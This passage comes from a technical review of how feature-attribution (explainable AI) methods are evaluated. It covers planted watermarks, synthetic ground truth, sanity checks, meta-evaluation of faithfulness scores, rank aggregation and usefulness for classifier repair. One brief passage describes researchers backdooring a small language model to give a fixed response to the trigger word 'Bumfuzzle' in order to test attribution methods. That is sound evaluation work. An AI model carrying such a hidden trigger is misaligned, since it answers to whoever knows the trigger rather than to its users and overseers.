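| LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |

The rank correlations understate how well the explanations rank the features. Fifteen features are tied at a true importance of zero, and an explanation that gives them tiny but unequal values can't reproduce the tie. Even if it ranked the five relevant features perfectly, its rank correlation would be only 0.76.

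The irrelevant share is harder to interpret. On two nonlinear tasks, Katakam's networks fitted their training labels perfectly, including labels that random noise had changed. They may have done this by using the supposedly irrelevant features to memorise individual cases. On one of these tasks, SHAP put 41% of its attribution on such features and AGOP-IxG put 24%. Some of that attribution may correctly describe what the network does, in which case a method that filters it out looks better than it should. Shuffling the irrelevant features in the test data and measuring the change in output would help settle whether the network uses them.

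Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the importances from the trained model itself. Their tabular inputs lie on a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They lower one feature by a single step and record the fall in output:

$$g_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ lowered by } 0.01)$$

The altered input is still on the grid, so it is never out of distribution, and the model doesn't have to be accurate. But $g_i$ is almost exactly the gradient multiplied by 0.01, so the gradient unsurprisingly scored 0.980 out of 1 for similarity to this ground truth, compared with 0.642 for Integrated Gradients and 0.601 for Kernel SHAP.

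The linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ shows the same effect. A tiny step in each feature gives true importances in the ratio 3 : 1, which the gradient matches exactly. Integrated Gradients, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 5, 9), gives (3, 5, 0). The similarity score scales each set of importances to add up to 1, then adds up the smaller value for each feature. Integrated Gradients scores 0.625, and it falls short of 1 only because it measures the effect of removing a feature, while the ground truth measures the effect of a tiny change. This ground truth suits an engineer who wants to know about small changes, but it doesn't show that the other methods are wrong about removal.

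### Planting a feature in real data

Suppose an evaluator adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer. The classifier can still diagnose the cancer from the tumour and ignore the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by making the original image less informative:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$, and flip it otherwise.
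2. Add the watermark according to the new label, for example to every positive image.
3. Train a classifier and test it on new images prepared in the same way.

A classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so accuracy clearly above that must come from using the watermark. With $r = ½$, the labels are random and only the watermark can predict them. On 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy by guessing is about $10^{-44}$.

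Zhou and colleagues built such a test from photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They planted one of five artefacts, such as a watermark, a blurred area or a change in brightness, and trained 100 networks with random labels. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the attribution should fall in the region that the artefact can alter. None of the five explanation methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there.

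A classifier can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class, so Zhou and colleagues also count attribution to the place where the watermark would have been. The methods often located the watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, so an engineer who looked only at negative predictions might miss the classifier's reliance on it.

They found a similar problem in text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier's accuracy was above 97%, so it must have used the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of only 10.3% of the total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Attention weights came first in Pruthi and colleagues' student test. The classifiers were different, but the contrast is a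 good reason not to take success on that test as proof that attention weights identify the features a model uses.

### Checking that the model uses the planted feature

High accuracy on random labels proves that the classifier uses the watermark, but it doesn't prove that the score depends on nothing else. A bird's plumage might raise the score slightly without changing the predicted class, and a faithful attribution would then give the plumage some credit. Zhou and colleagues consider such distractions too small to excuse the low shares they found. An evaluator can measure them directly, because both versions of every image are available:

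$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \big[ f(x \text{ with the watermark}) - f(x \text{ without it}) \big]$$

A large $\Delta$ shows that the classifier uses the watermark. To find out whether it uses much else, the evaluator keeps the watermark, swaps the photograph underneath, and checks whether the score changes much. Adding the watermark to images that lack it is also useful, because removal alone can miss its effect. For example, if a model computes the OR of watermark and lung shadow, removing the watermark from an image that has both doesn't change the score.

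Skipping these checks can invalidate a benchmark. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. Its designers had assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. But a model trained on these images was accurate when given the background alone, the animal alone, or both, so an explanation that highlighted the animal could also have been correct.

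Lee and colleagues' image test leaves a similar question open. They placed shapes on textured backgrounds that did not predict the label. Three gradient-based methods put about 95% of their attribution on or right next to the shape with a convolutional network, but only about 70% with a vision transformer. The explanations may have been worse for the transformer, or the transformer may have reacted to the backgrounds. Swapping the backgrounds would show which was the case.

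BAM, a benchmark that Yang and Kim published in 2019, compares explanations across models. It pastes objects from one photo collection onto scenes from another and gives each image two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. An explanation should highlight the object more for a classifier of objects than for a classifier of scenes. This assumes less than a benchmark that requires all the attribution to fall on the object. But it still assumes that the two classifiers rely on different features, and Zhou and colleagues object to one version of the test for this reason. If both the scene and the pasted object predict the scene label, the classifier may use only the scene, so the object need not receive any credit. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add that comparing models does not measure how accurate each explanation is.

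### Images with removable parts

Cutting a wing out of a photograph leaves a gap, and choosing a baseline to fill it causes problems. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by using birds drawn by computer. Each bird has one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 serve as species. To remove the wings, the software draws the same scene again without them.

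A bird without wings would still be unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore include birds with missing parts among the 50,000 training images. They label all species that match the remaining parts as equally valid. To check whether the classifier depends on the background, they also measure how often removing a background object lowers the score for the correct species by less than 5%.

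A part's importance is the drop in the model's output when that part is removed. To score an attribution, the evaluator can sum its pixel values within each part and correlate these sums with the measured drops. This ground truth reflects the parts the trained model uses, even if it doesn't use all the parts that define a species.

This test assumes that parts can be removed one at a time, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, both get an importance of zero, like the two features in the OR model. Another of their tests handles this case better by listing every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species, then comparing the parts an explanation highlights with the set that matches them best. But that test depends on the classifier having learned the species correctly, so Hesse and colleagues leave out misclassified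 images.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned these birds into time series by tracing each outline and recording its distance from a central point, so removing the wings changes one stretch of the series. RISE matched the measured importances most closely, with a similarity of 0.522, and Kernel SHAP scored 0.007. Removing a part can also change the length of the outline and shift all the later points, so some of the measured effect may come from the shift.

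### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a randomisation test that doesn't require the evaluator to know which features are important. The evaluator explains a prediction, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, usually starting from the output layer, and explains it again. The network has lost what it learned, so the explanation should change. A second version compares the network's explanations with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps, which resembled the output of an edge detector, stayed much the same.

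In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method could fail a sanity check because of the task chosen for the test. If an image contains a single digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and similar maps would then be correct for both. In experiments on their own simple tasks, they found that some conclusions from the original checks might be due more to the tasks than to the methods.

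Binder and colleagues raised two more problems in 2023, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Randomising the upper layers leaves the activity in the lower layers intact, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. For example, if two neurons have activities of 10 and 0.1, and the layer above gives each a random weight from the same normal distribution, the first neuron still contributes more to the output about 99.4% of the time. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps can score very well, because noise changes completely every time.

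The check can therefore expose a method that ignores the model, provided the task gives the two networks different things to respond to. It shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass, because an explanation that changes more isn't necessarily more accurate.

### From planted features to natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that planted features are too simple. A watermark has sharp edges and a fixed position, whereas a natural spurious feature might be a slight difference in contrast between two scanners. Lee et al. and Miró-Nicolau et al. both warn that results on their benchmarks may not hold in real applications.

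The limited evidence suggests that scores are less likely to carry over than rankings. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They trained one version more aggressively, which cut its accuracy on a maths test from about 50% to 8%. Occlusion scored 1.000 on this version and 0.078 on the other for how much attribution it gave the trigger word. Yet the five methods they tested ranked in the same order on both versions.

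Rankings from synthetic data don't always hold on real data either. On Katakam's synthetic tables, AGOP-IxG had the best rank correlation in all three tasks. On real census data, it came last of five methods in a version of ROAR, the test that removes features and retrains the model. This is weak evidence against AGOP-IxG, because the gap between first and last was only about 1.7% and ROAR tests global importance in a retrained model. But the synthetic result still has no support from real data.

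More realistic images may not solve the problem. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. The subtlety of the artefacts may matter more than realism. When Zhou and colleagues varied how visible their artefacts were, SHAP gave more attribution to a watermark as its letters grew larger, even though the networks also relied on the small letters. Yet people are most likely to need an explanation to find an artefact when it is faint.

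A method's failure to highlight a planted feature is more informative than its success. If a classifier depends entirely on an obvious watermark and the method misses it, we have little reason to trust the method to find a subtler fault. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before analysing the real model, which involves training models that must use certain known features and checking that the planned explanation method highlights them. The dry run will be more relevant if it uses the same kind of data and network as the real application, and if the planted features include faint and spread-out ones as well as a watermark.

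## Checking the scores and combining them into a ranking

An evaluator can test a faithfulness score without knowing the true feature importances by adding noise to an explanation to make it worse. The noise should lower the score. If it often raises the score instead, the score does not measure faithfulness. Researchers call such tests of scores meta-evaluation.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

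Selbæk and Hammer tested five established scores this way, along with their own, which adds up one curve per feature to predict the model's outputs. They made four damaged copies of each explanation. In three, they added random noise to each curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of the curve. In the fourth, they shuffled the values along each curve, so the effects kept their sizes but no longer matched the feature values. For example, if the original curve showed a high income raising a credit score, the shuffled curve might show the same rise at a low income.

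They did this for four explanation methods and four kinds of model on 13 real datasets. They counted how often each score rated the original above the damaged copy, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Score | Half noise | Double noise | Shuffled | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Adding up curves (their own) | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
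| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

The difference between the top two is too small to establish with 13 datasets (p = 0.37).

Sparseness and complexity did worse than guessing because they measure how concentrated an explanation is. Complexity is the entropy of the attributions' shares of the total:

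$$\text{Complexity} = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

A low value is good because it means that a few features receive most of the attribution. Sparseness is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all features receive the same attribution and close to 1 when one of many features receives all of it, so a high value is good.

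Suppose four features contribute equally to a prediction, so a faithful explanation is (1, 1, 1, 1). Its complexity is 2, the highest possible value for four features, and its sparseness is 0. Noise might turn it into (2, 0.5, 1, 0.5). Complexity then falls to 1.75 and sparseness rises to 0.31, so both scores improve even though three of the four attributions are now wrong. Neither formula uses the model's output, so neither can detect the errors. Selbæk and Hammer explain their results in the same way, saying that noise tends to inflate the attribution of an arbitrary feature.

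A short explanation may still be easier to use, so these scores can be worth reporting. But a benchmark that averages them with faithfulness scores may rank a method higher because it is noisy.

Infidelity usually detected the noise, but it rated the shuffled explanation above the original in about two thirds of cases. Selbæk and Hammer think it responds mainly to the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. A mismatch in units may also have contributed, because infidelity treats attributions as rates per unit of change, while the curves give total contributions.

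Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly:

$$\text{Max-sensitivity} = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \; \| \phi(x') - \phi(x) \|$$

Here $r$ is the largest change in the input that the evaluator allows, and a lower score is better. Max-sensitivity compares explanations only with each other, not with the model's output. It probably passed the test because noise makes the curves jagged, so a small change in income can cause a large jump in its attribution. It would not detect some other kinds of damage. For example, reversing the sign of every attribution makes every effect point the wrong way, but the differences between explanations stay the same size, so max-sensitivity does not change. Faithfulness correlation would fall from 0.8 to −0.8. An explanation that is identical for all inputs gets a perfect max-sensitivity of 0 for any model.

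Selbæk and Hammer caution that their test may suit some scores better than others, because they damaged the curves, and three of the six scores use attributions taken from those curves. Corrupting the attributions before turning them into curves might produce a different order. They regard the failures as more conclusive, because a score that rates a shuffled explanation above the original is not measuring faithfulness.

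Tomsett and colleagues had already found, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), that scores can rank explanation methods inconsistently from one image to another. MetaQuantus (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) tests scores with both minor and severe disturbances. A good score should barely change under the minor ones and change a lot under the severe ones.

### Finer differences and a floor

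Detecting heavy damage is easier than ranking two competent methods. Selbæk and Hammer's score and faithfulness correlation both did very well on the damage test. But when the two scores were used to rank the four undamaged methods on the same model and data, the rank correlation between them averaged only 0.45. If there is a single correct order, at least one of the scores must often get it wrong.

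The settings of a score can also make it useless. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs. One classifier was a convolutional network, and the other seven were vision transformers of various designs, including a hybrid with convolutions. The average faithfulness correlations were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and no method was reliably better than the others across the classifiers.

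The contrast with the damage test may come from how much of the input the evaluators replaced. Selbæk and Hammer replaced 30% of the features at a time and drew 50 random sets. Nishankar and colleagues replaced 224 of the 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, and drew 20 sets. A correlation computed from 20 sets has a standard deviation of about 0.23 when the two quantities are unrelated. The scores for individual images had standard deviations of roughly 0.22 to 0.25, so the scores may have been almost entirely noise. Replacing 224 pixels is the default in Quantus, a widely used software library for scoring explanations, so other evaluators could easily have the same problem.

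One way to check the scores is to apply them to explanations that contain no information about the classifier. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 scores on nine real methods and three dummies: random pixels, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of the image. They found limits to how reliably the scores rank methods. The bright spot is harder to beat than random pixels because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. It may even be a fairly accurate explanation for some photographs, so a method that only matches its score has not necessarily failed, though it adds little.

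Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4* (2023), a benchmark for image and text classifiers, also included random explanations. These are some of their results for a ResNet50:

| Explanation | Drop in output, most important pixels first | Advantage over removing the least important first | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 |
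| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 |

In the first column, removing random pixels already scores 0.599, because most of the drop happens whichever pixels are removed. Grad-CAM beats random by only 0.029, about a quarter of Integrated Gradients' 0.110, even though its raw score is nearly as high. The second column removes this effect by subtracting the result for the opposite order, and Grad-CAM leads there. Each of the three real methods comes first in one column, so someone could make any of them the winner by reporting only that column.

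M4 also scores a method by comparing its explanation of one model with its average explanation across several models. This rewards consistency more than faithfulness. A method that returned the same edge map for every model would match the average exactly and get a perfect score.

### Merging several scores

When several scores survive these checks, the evaluator still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose three methods receive the following scores, all on a scale where 1 is best:

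| Method | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean score | Mean rank | Mean after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 2.33 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 2.33 | −0.31 |

A has the best mean score because of its large lead on score 1. B has the best mean rank because it comes first on scores 2 and 3, and ranks don't reflect the size of a lead. The last column standardises each score by subtracting its average over the three methods and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the small differences on scores 2 and 3 count as much as the large ones on score 1, and A drops from first to last.

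Taking the mean of the scores is reasonable if an increase of 0.1 is equally valuable on every score. If one score is a correlation and another is an error without an upper limit, their mean has no clear interpretation, and using ranks is safer.

Weights can change the winner too. If score 1 has weight $w$ and the other two scores share the rest equally, A beats B on the weighted mean score when $w$ exceeds 0.2, but on the weighted mean rank only when $w$ exceeds ⅔. An evaluator who cares mostly about score 1 should say so before seeing the results.

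Another weakness of ranks is that they depend on which other methods are included. Suppose the evaluator adds four variants of A that score between 0.5 and 0.9 on score 1 and below 0.5 on the others. B now comes sixth on score 1, so its mean rank worsens to 2.67. A stays at 2.33 and wins, although neither method's scores have changed. Real benchmarks often include several closely related methods, such as Grad-CAM and its variants.

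Similar scores create the same problem, because combining them counts the same property more than once. Stassin and colleagues found Kendall rank correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 between sparseness and complexity, so averaging the two mostly counts how concentrated an explanation is twice over.

The largest of these benchmarks, LATEC, shows how much this can matter. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues used it to evaluate 17 explanation methods with 20 scores: 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness (how stable an explanation is under small changes) and three for complexity. They took each score's median over many inputs, averaged the medians over datasets and networks, and ranked the methods on each score separately.

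They recommend Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, as a first choice. It had the best mean rank for robustness on images, 4.2, ahead of the plain gradient with 5.5. But it came first only on three closely related scores, which ranked the 17 methods almost identically, and it came ninth, seventh and sixth on the other three. If the related scores are counted as one, its mean rank becomes about 5.8, which is still the best but only just ahead of Guided Backpropagation with 6.3. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network.

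On three-dimensional scans, three of the faithfulness scores ranked the 17 methods in exactly the same order. That looks more like a shared technical problem than independent agreement. Gradient times input has the best mean rank across all 11 scores, but DeepLIFT overtakes it when those three are excluded.

Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), combine results by counting wins. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, contains 26 test cases, each with its own combination of dataset, network and order of removing pixels. Let $P_{pq}$ be the share of cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$. Meta-Rank looks for one overall score $\kappa$ per method such that

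$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P_{pq}}{1 - P_{pq}}$$

If two methods win 13 cases each, the difference between them is 0. If one wins 20 and the other wins 6, the difference is 1.2. If one wins every case, the formula gives infinity, so the evaluator needs a separate rule for that case.

Gradient times input scored highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07 and DeepLIFT at 1.08. By the formula, Gradient times input would beat Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases, so the two are nearly level. Duan and colleagues expect that a more diverse set of cases will cancel out much of the bias from masking pixels. That would work if the bias differed between cases, but if all the cases use the same baseline, the bias may favour methods that share it every time, and adding more cases will not help.

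Instead of averaging scores, the evaluator could set a pass mark, first excluding any method that fails to beat a random explanation on faithfulness, then comparing the rest on stability or the computation they need. This would guard against a high average hiding poor faithfulness, as could happen with attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, attention rollout was the most stable method on a standard vision transformer, with a max-sensitivity of 0.090. But its maps were nearly flat, and it scored lowest on faithfulness estimate, a correlation between attributions and drops in output. The pass mark needs its own justification, though, since a small change in the threshold may exclude a different method.

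It is often better not to merge the scores. On images, occlusion had a mean faithfulness rank of 9.3 in LATEC, close to the middle, but it ranked second on faithfulness correlation and 15th on deletion. The mean makes occlusion look mediocre, when it seems to be very good or very poor depending on what is measured. Klein and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation of the ranks as well as their mean.

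### How much the order changes

LATEC covers photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds (shapes described by a set of points in space), with three datasets and three networks for each. The best method for faithfulness depended strongly on the kind of data:

| Method | Mean faithfulness rank on images | On point clouds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 8.0 |
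| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 5.2 |
| Expected from random ranks | 9.0 | 7.5 |

DeepSHAP did best on images, and LIME did best on point clouds. Expected Gradients did well on images for both faithfulness and robustness, but its faithfulness rank on point clouds was slightly worse than random ranks would give. It also came last on all three complexity scores for images, while LRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, came first on all three. Given the damage test, these complexity results are weak evidence for preferring LRP to Expected Gradients. LRP's mean faithfulness rank on images was 12.5.

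Klein and colleagues also tested whether the faithfulness scores ranked each method more consistently than chance. For images, they did in 44% of cases on average. The ranks for Expected Gradients were more consistent than chance in every combination of dataset and network, while those for occlusion never were. With only 11 scores per test, the tests may have missed some real agreement, but a researcher who picked one or two of the scores could easily get an unrepresentative result.

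Klein and colleagues found that a ranking usually carries over to another network or dataset of the same kind, except for LRP, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM's variants. But when Duan and colleagues compared eight methods, the rankings usually did not carry over. Only two of 18 comparisons between networks and five of 18 between datasets had a rank correlation above 0.8, which they called strong. Guided Backpropagation, for example, did very well for a VGG19 network on ImageNet but was third from the bottom for the same design on food photographs.

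That threshold is demanding, because with eight methods, moving one by four places is enough to push the correlation below 0.8. But a move that large matters to someone who wants to know which method is best. The rankings were much steadier across training stages of the same network, which suggests that an engineer does not need to repeat a benchmark after every small training update.

Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, the removal test with less conspicuous fills, on four of their cases. No two of the rankings correlated strongly, not even those for the two orders of removal on the same network and dataset.

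Nishankar and colleagues found similar changes among newer networks. They checked whether the brightest pixel in each map fell inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM passed on 98% of photographs with the convolutional network, but on 55% with one of the transformers that use a simplified form of attention, which is below the roughly 61% expected from a random pixel. Grad-CAM++, a variant, fell from 97% to 49% on a standard vision transformer. Across all pairs of networks, the average correlation between the two networks' rankings of the methods was 0.35, compared with 0 for shuffled rankings.

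This is a crude measure of plausibility, not faithfulness. Grad-CAM scored 100% on three transformers, but between 0.51 and 0.60 when Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the map lay within the object's exact outline. By that second measure, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The networks differ in size as well as design, so the study cannot show that attention alone causes the changes. It does give a good reason not to choose an explanation method for a modern transformer based on results from a ResNet50.

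### Separating real differences from chance

A ranking can be unreliable even when it is based on thousands of test images. Selbæk and Hammer had 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, but only 13 real datasets. The 80 results from each dataset share most of their training data. If those results were nearly identical, treating them as independent would make the standard error about nine times too small. Selbæk and Hammer therefore averaged the results within each dataset and used the dataset as the unit of replication, because a result has to be tested on different datasets before it can be considered general.

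They then compared methods in pairs. If $\bar d$ is the average difference between two methods over $n$ datasets, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Pairing helps because some datasets give every method a high score and others give every method a low one. Taking the difference between two methods' scores on each dataset removes that variation.

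Comparing many methods also produces false positives. LATEC's 17 methods form 136 pairs, so at the usual 5% level we would expect about seven significant differences by chance even if all the methods were equally good. Selbæk and Hammer used Holm's correction for their six comparisons. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

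Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods that run on all eight networks and used a Friedman test, which checks whether the mean ranks differ more than chance would allow. Where they did, a follow-up test gave the smallest difference in mean rank that counts as significant:

$$\text{CD} = q \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

For $k = 11$ methods and $N = 8$ networks, the constant $q$ is about 3.22, and the critical difference is 5.34 ranks. That is roughly half the scale, so the data can separate the best methods from the worst. For example, RISE was significantly more stable than LIME. But the data give little evidence about the order of neighbours in the table. To detect a difference of one rank, the test would need about 230 networks. All eight networks were also given the same ImageNet photographs, so adding networks would not show whether the order holds on X-rays.

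A few extreme cases can distort an average. In a second run on 100 photographs, Grad-CAM++ had a median max-sensitivity of 2.0 on the standard vision transformer but a mean of 18.1, with one photograph reaching 523. Reporting only the mean hides both the median, which better describes the typical photograph, and the maximum, which is useful to someone worried about rare failures.

No test can correct for choices that researchers make after seeing the results. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much heatmaps for chest X-rays overlapped before and after the final stage of training. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, the overlap was 0.777 for the network InceptionV3 and 0.699 for DenseNet201, so InceptionV3 looked more stable. With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed, with 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for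 DenseNet201. A developer who preferred InceptionV3 could publish only the LayerCAM comparison. To prevent this, an evaluator can write down the datasets, scores, baselines, sample sizes, exclusions and merging rule before the first run, then report every planned comparison.

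## Defining usefulness for improving a classifier

An explanation method can come first on every planned score and still be little help to an engineer with a faulty classifier. To measure that help, an evaluator compares what engineers achieve with the explanations and without them. The comparison means little until the evaluator has named five things. For the X-ray classifier that relies on a watermark, they might be:

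- **User:** a machine-learning engineer with no medical training
- **Fault:** the classifier relies on the watermark
- **Permitted repairs:** editing the training images and retraining
- **Budget:** two hours
- **Test data:** X-rays from hospitals that don't use the watermark

The usefulness of an explanation method $E$ is then

$$U(E) = A(\text{after repair with } E) - A(\text{after repair without } E)$$

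where $A$ is performance on the test data, and everything except the explanations is the same on both sides.

The choice of user limits what can count as a repair. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and listed 60 actions that these participants would take with 12 kinds of information. Some actions were practical, such as calling a pharmacist, but others were only changes of belief. One doctor wanted to see the model's variables but could name no action except trusting the application more. Greater trust does not change the classifier, so it adds nothing to $U$. Mansi and colleagues advise developers to state which action each piece of information should lead to, and then check whether users take that action.

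### An example with two budgets

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier has an accuracy of 60% on the test data. Engineers who see only its predictions raise its accuracy to 70%, whether they have half an hour or two hours. With method P they reach 78% in two hours, and with method Q they reach 74% in half an hour.

| Information | Time | Accuracy after repair | Rise from 60% | Usefulness |
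|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | either | 70% | 10 points | none, by definition |
| Predictions and method P | 2 hours | 78% | 18 points | 8 points |
| Predictions and method Q | ½ hour | 74% | 14 points | 4 points |

A comparison of accuracy before and after repair would credit P with 18 points, although engineers could have gained 10 of them without it.

P is the better choice for an engineer with two hours and one classifier. Q is the only method known to work in half an hour. If the engineer has two hours for four equally faulty classifiers, Q brings all four to 74%, while P brings one to 78% and leaves three at 60%. P's average of 64.5% is worse than using no explanations.

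The control group needs the same amount of time as the group it is compared with. Suppose engineers who saw only the predictions reached 68% in half an hour and 73% in two hours. P's gain would then be 5 points and Q's would be 6, so the order would reverse.

### A test set that matches the intended use

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same spurious features. A correct repair that stops a classifier from using one of these features can therefore lower its test accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier that detects collapsed lungs. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube does well on such images but may miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

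Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, measured this effect on photographs of celebrities. They trained two networks on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. Only one network received the spurious feature, a label for whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings label | Accuracy without it |
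|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised it by almost 26 points for people with earrings and no lipstick. If the four groups were equally common where the classifier is used, the same removal would raise accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. An explanation that led an engineer to make this repair would look harmful on the first test set but useful on one with equal groups.

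Accuracy can fall because the remaining features are too noisy to predict the label well, or because the removal damages them. Khani and Liang found a third reason, which applies even when the remaining features determine the label exactly. Let the target be $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature be $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. Suppose there is a single training example, with $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$, and training picks the weights that fit it and have the lowest sum of squares. Without $s$, the model learns $2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$. With $s$, it learns $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The correct weight for $z_2$ is 2, so the spurious feature brings the model closer to the truth whenever $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

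A repair can also make another fault worse. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick classifier that also used earrings, accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The test data should therefore cover other suspected faults as well as the one being repaired.

Data from a different source is not always a suitable test. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) examined the leading datasets for testing models under changed conditions. On most of them, models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better after the change, which suggests that the change did not make spurious features harmful. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse this relationship. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution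 Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an average can also hide failures, so it is worth reporting accuracy separately for cases with and without the suspected feature.

Ideally, the test data are labelled cases from the place where the classifier will be used. In simulations for *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), two different changes had the same effect on the distribution of the inputs, so unlabelled inputs could not be used to tell which change had occurred. Yet keeping a certain feature was better after one change, and dropping it was better after a large version of the other.

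### Explanations as signals for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a more general way to define usefulness. They treat an explanation as a signal, and value it by how much it improves a decision. A decision problem consists of an unknown state of the world $s$, a set of actions $a$, a utility $u(a, s)$ for each combination, and the probabilities that link the state to the available signals. An ideal reasoner who knows these probabilities and sees a signal $V$ can expect

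$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v} \Big[ \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[ u(a, s) \mid V = v \big] \Big]$$

With no signal, the reasoner picks the action that is best on average and expects $R_\varnothing$. Guo and colleagues use such benchmarks to define three quantities. In the table's invented example, half of the patients have a disease, and doctors who already see an X-ray and a model's prediction judge whether each patient has it.

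| Value of explanation | Comparison | Example |
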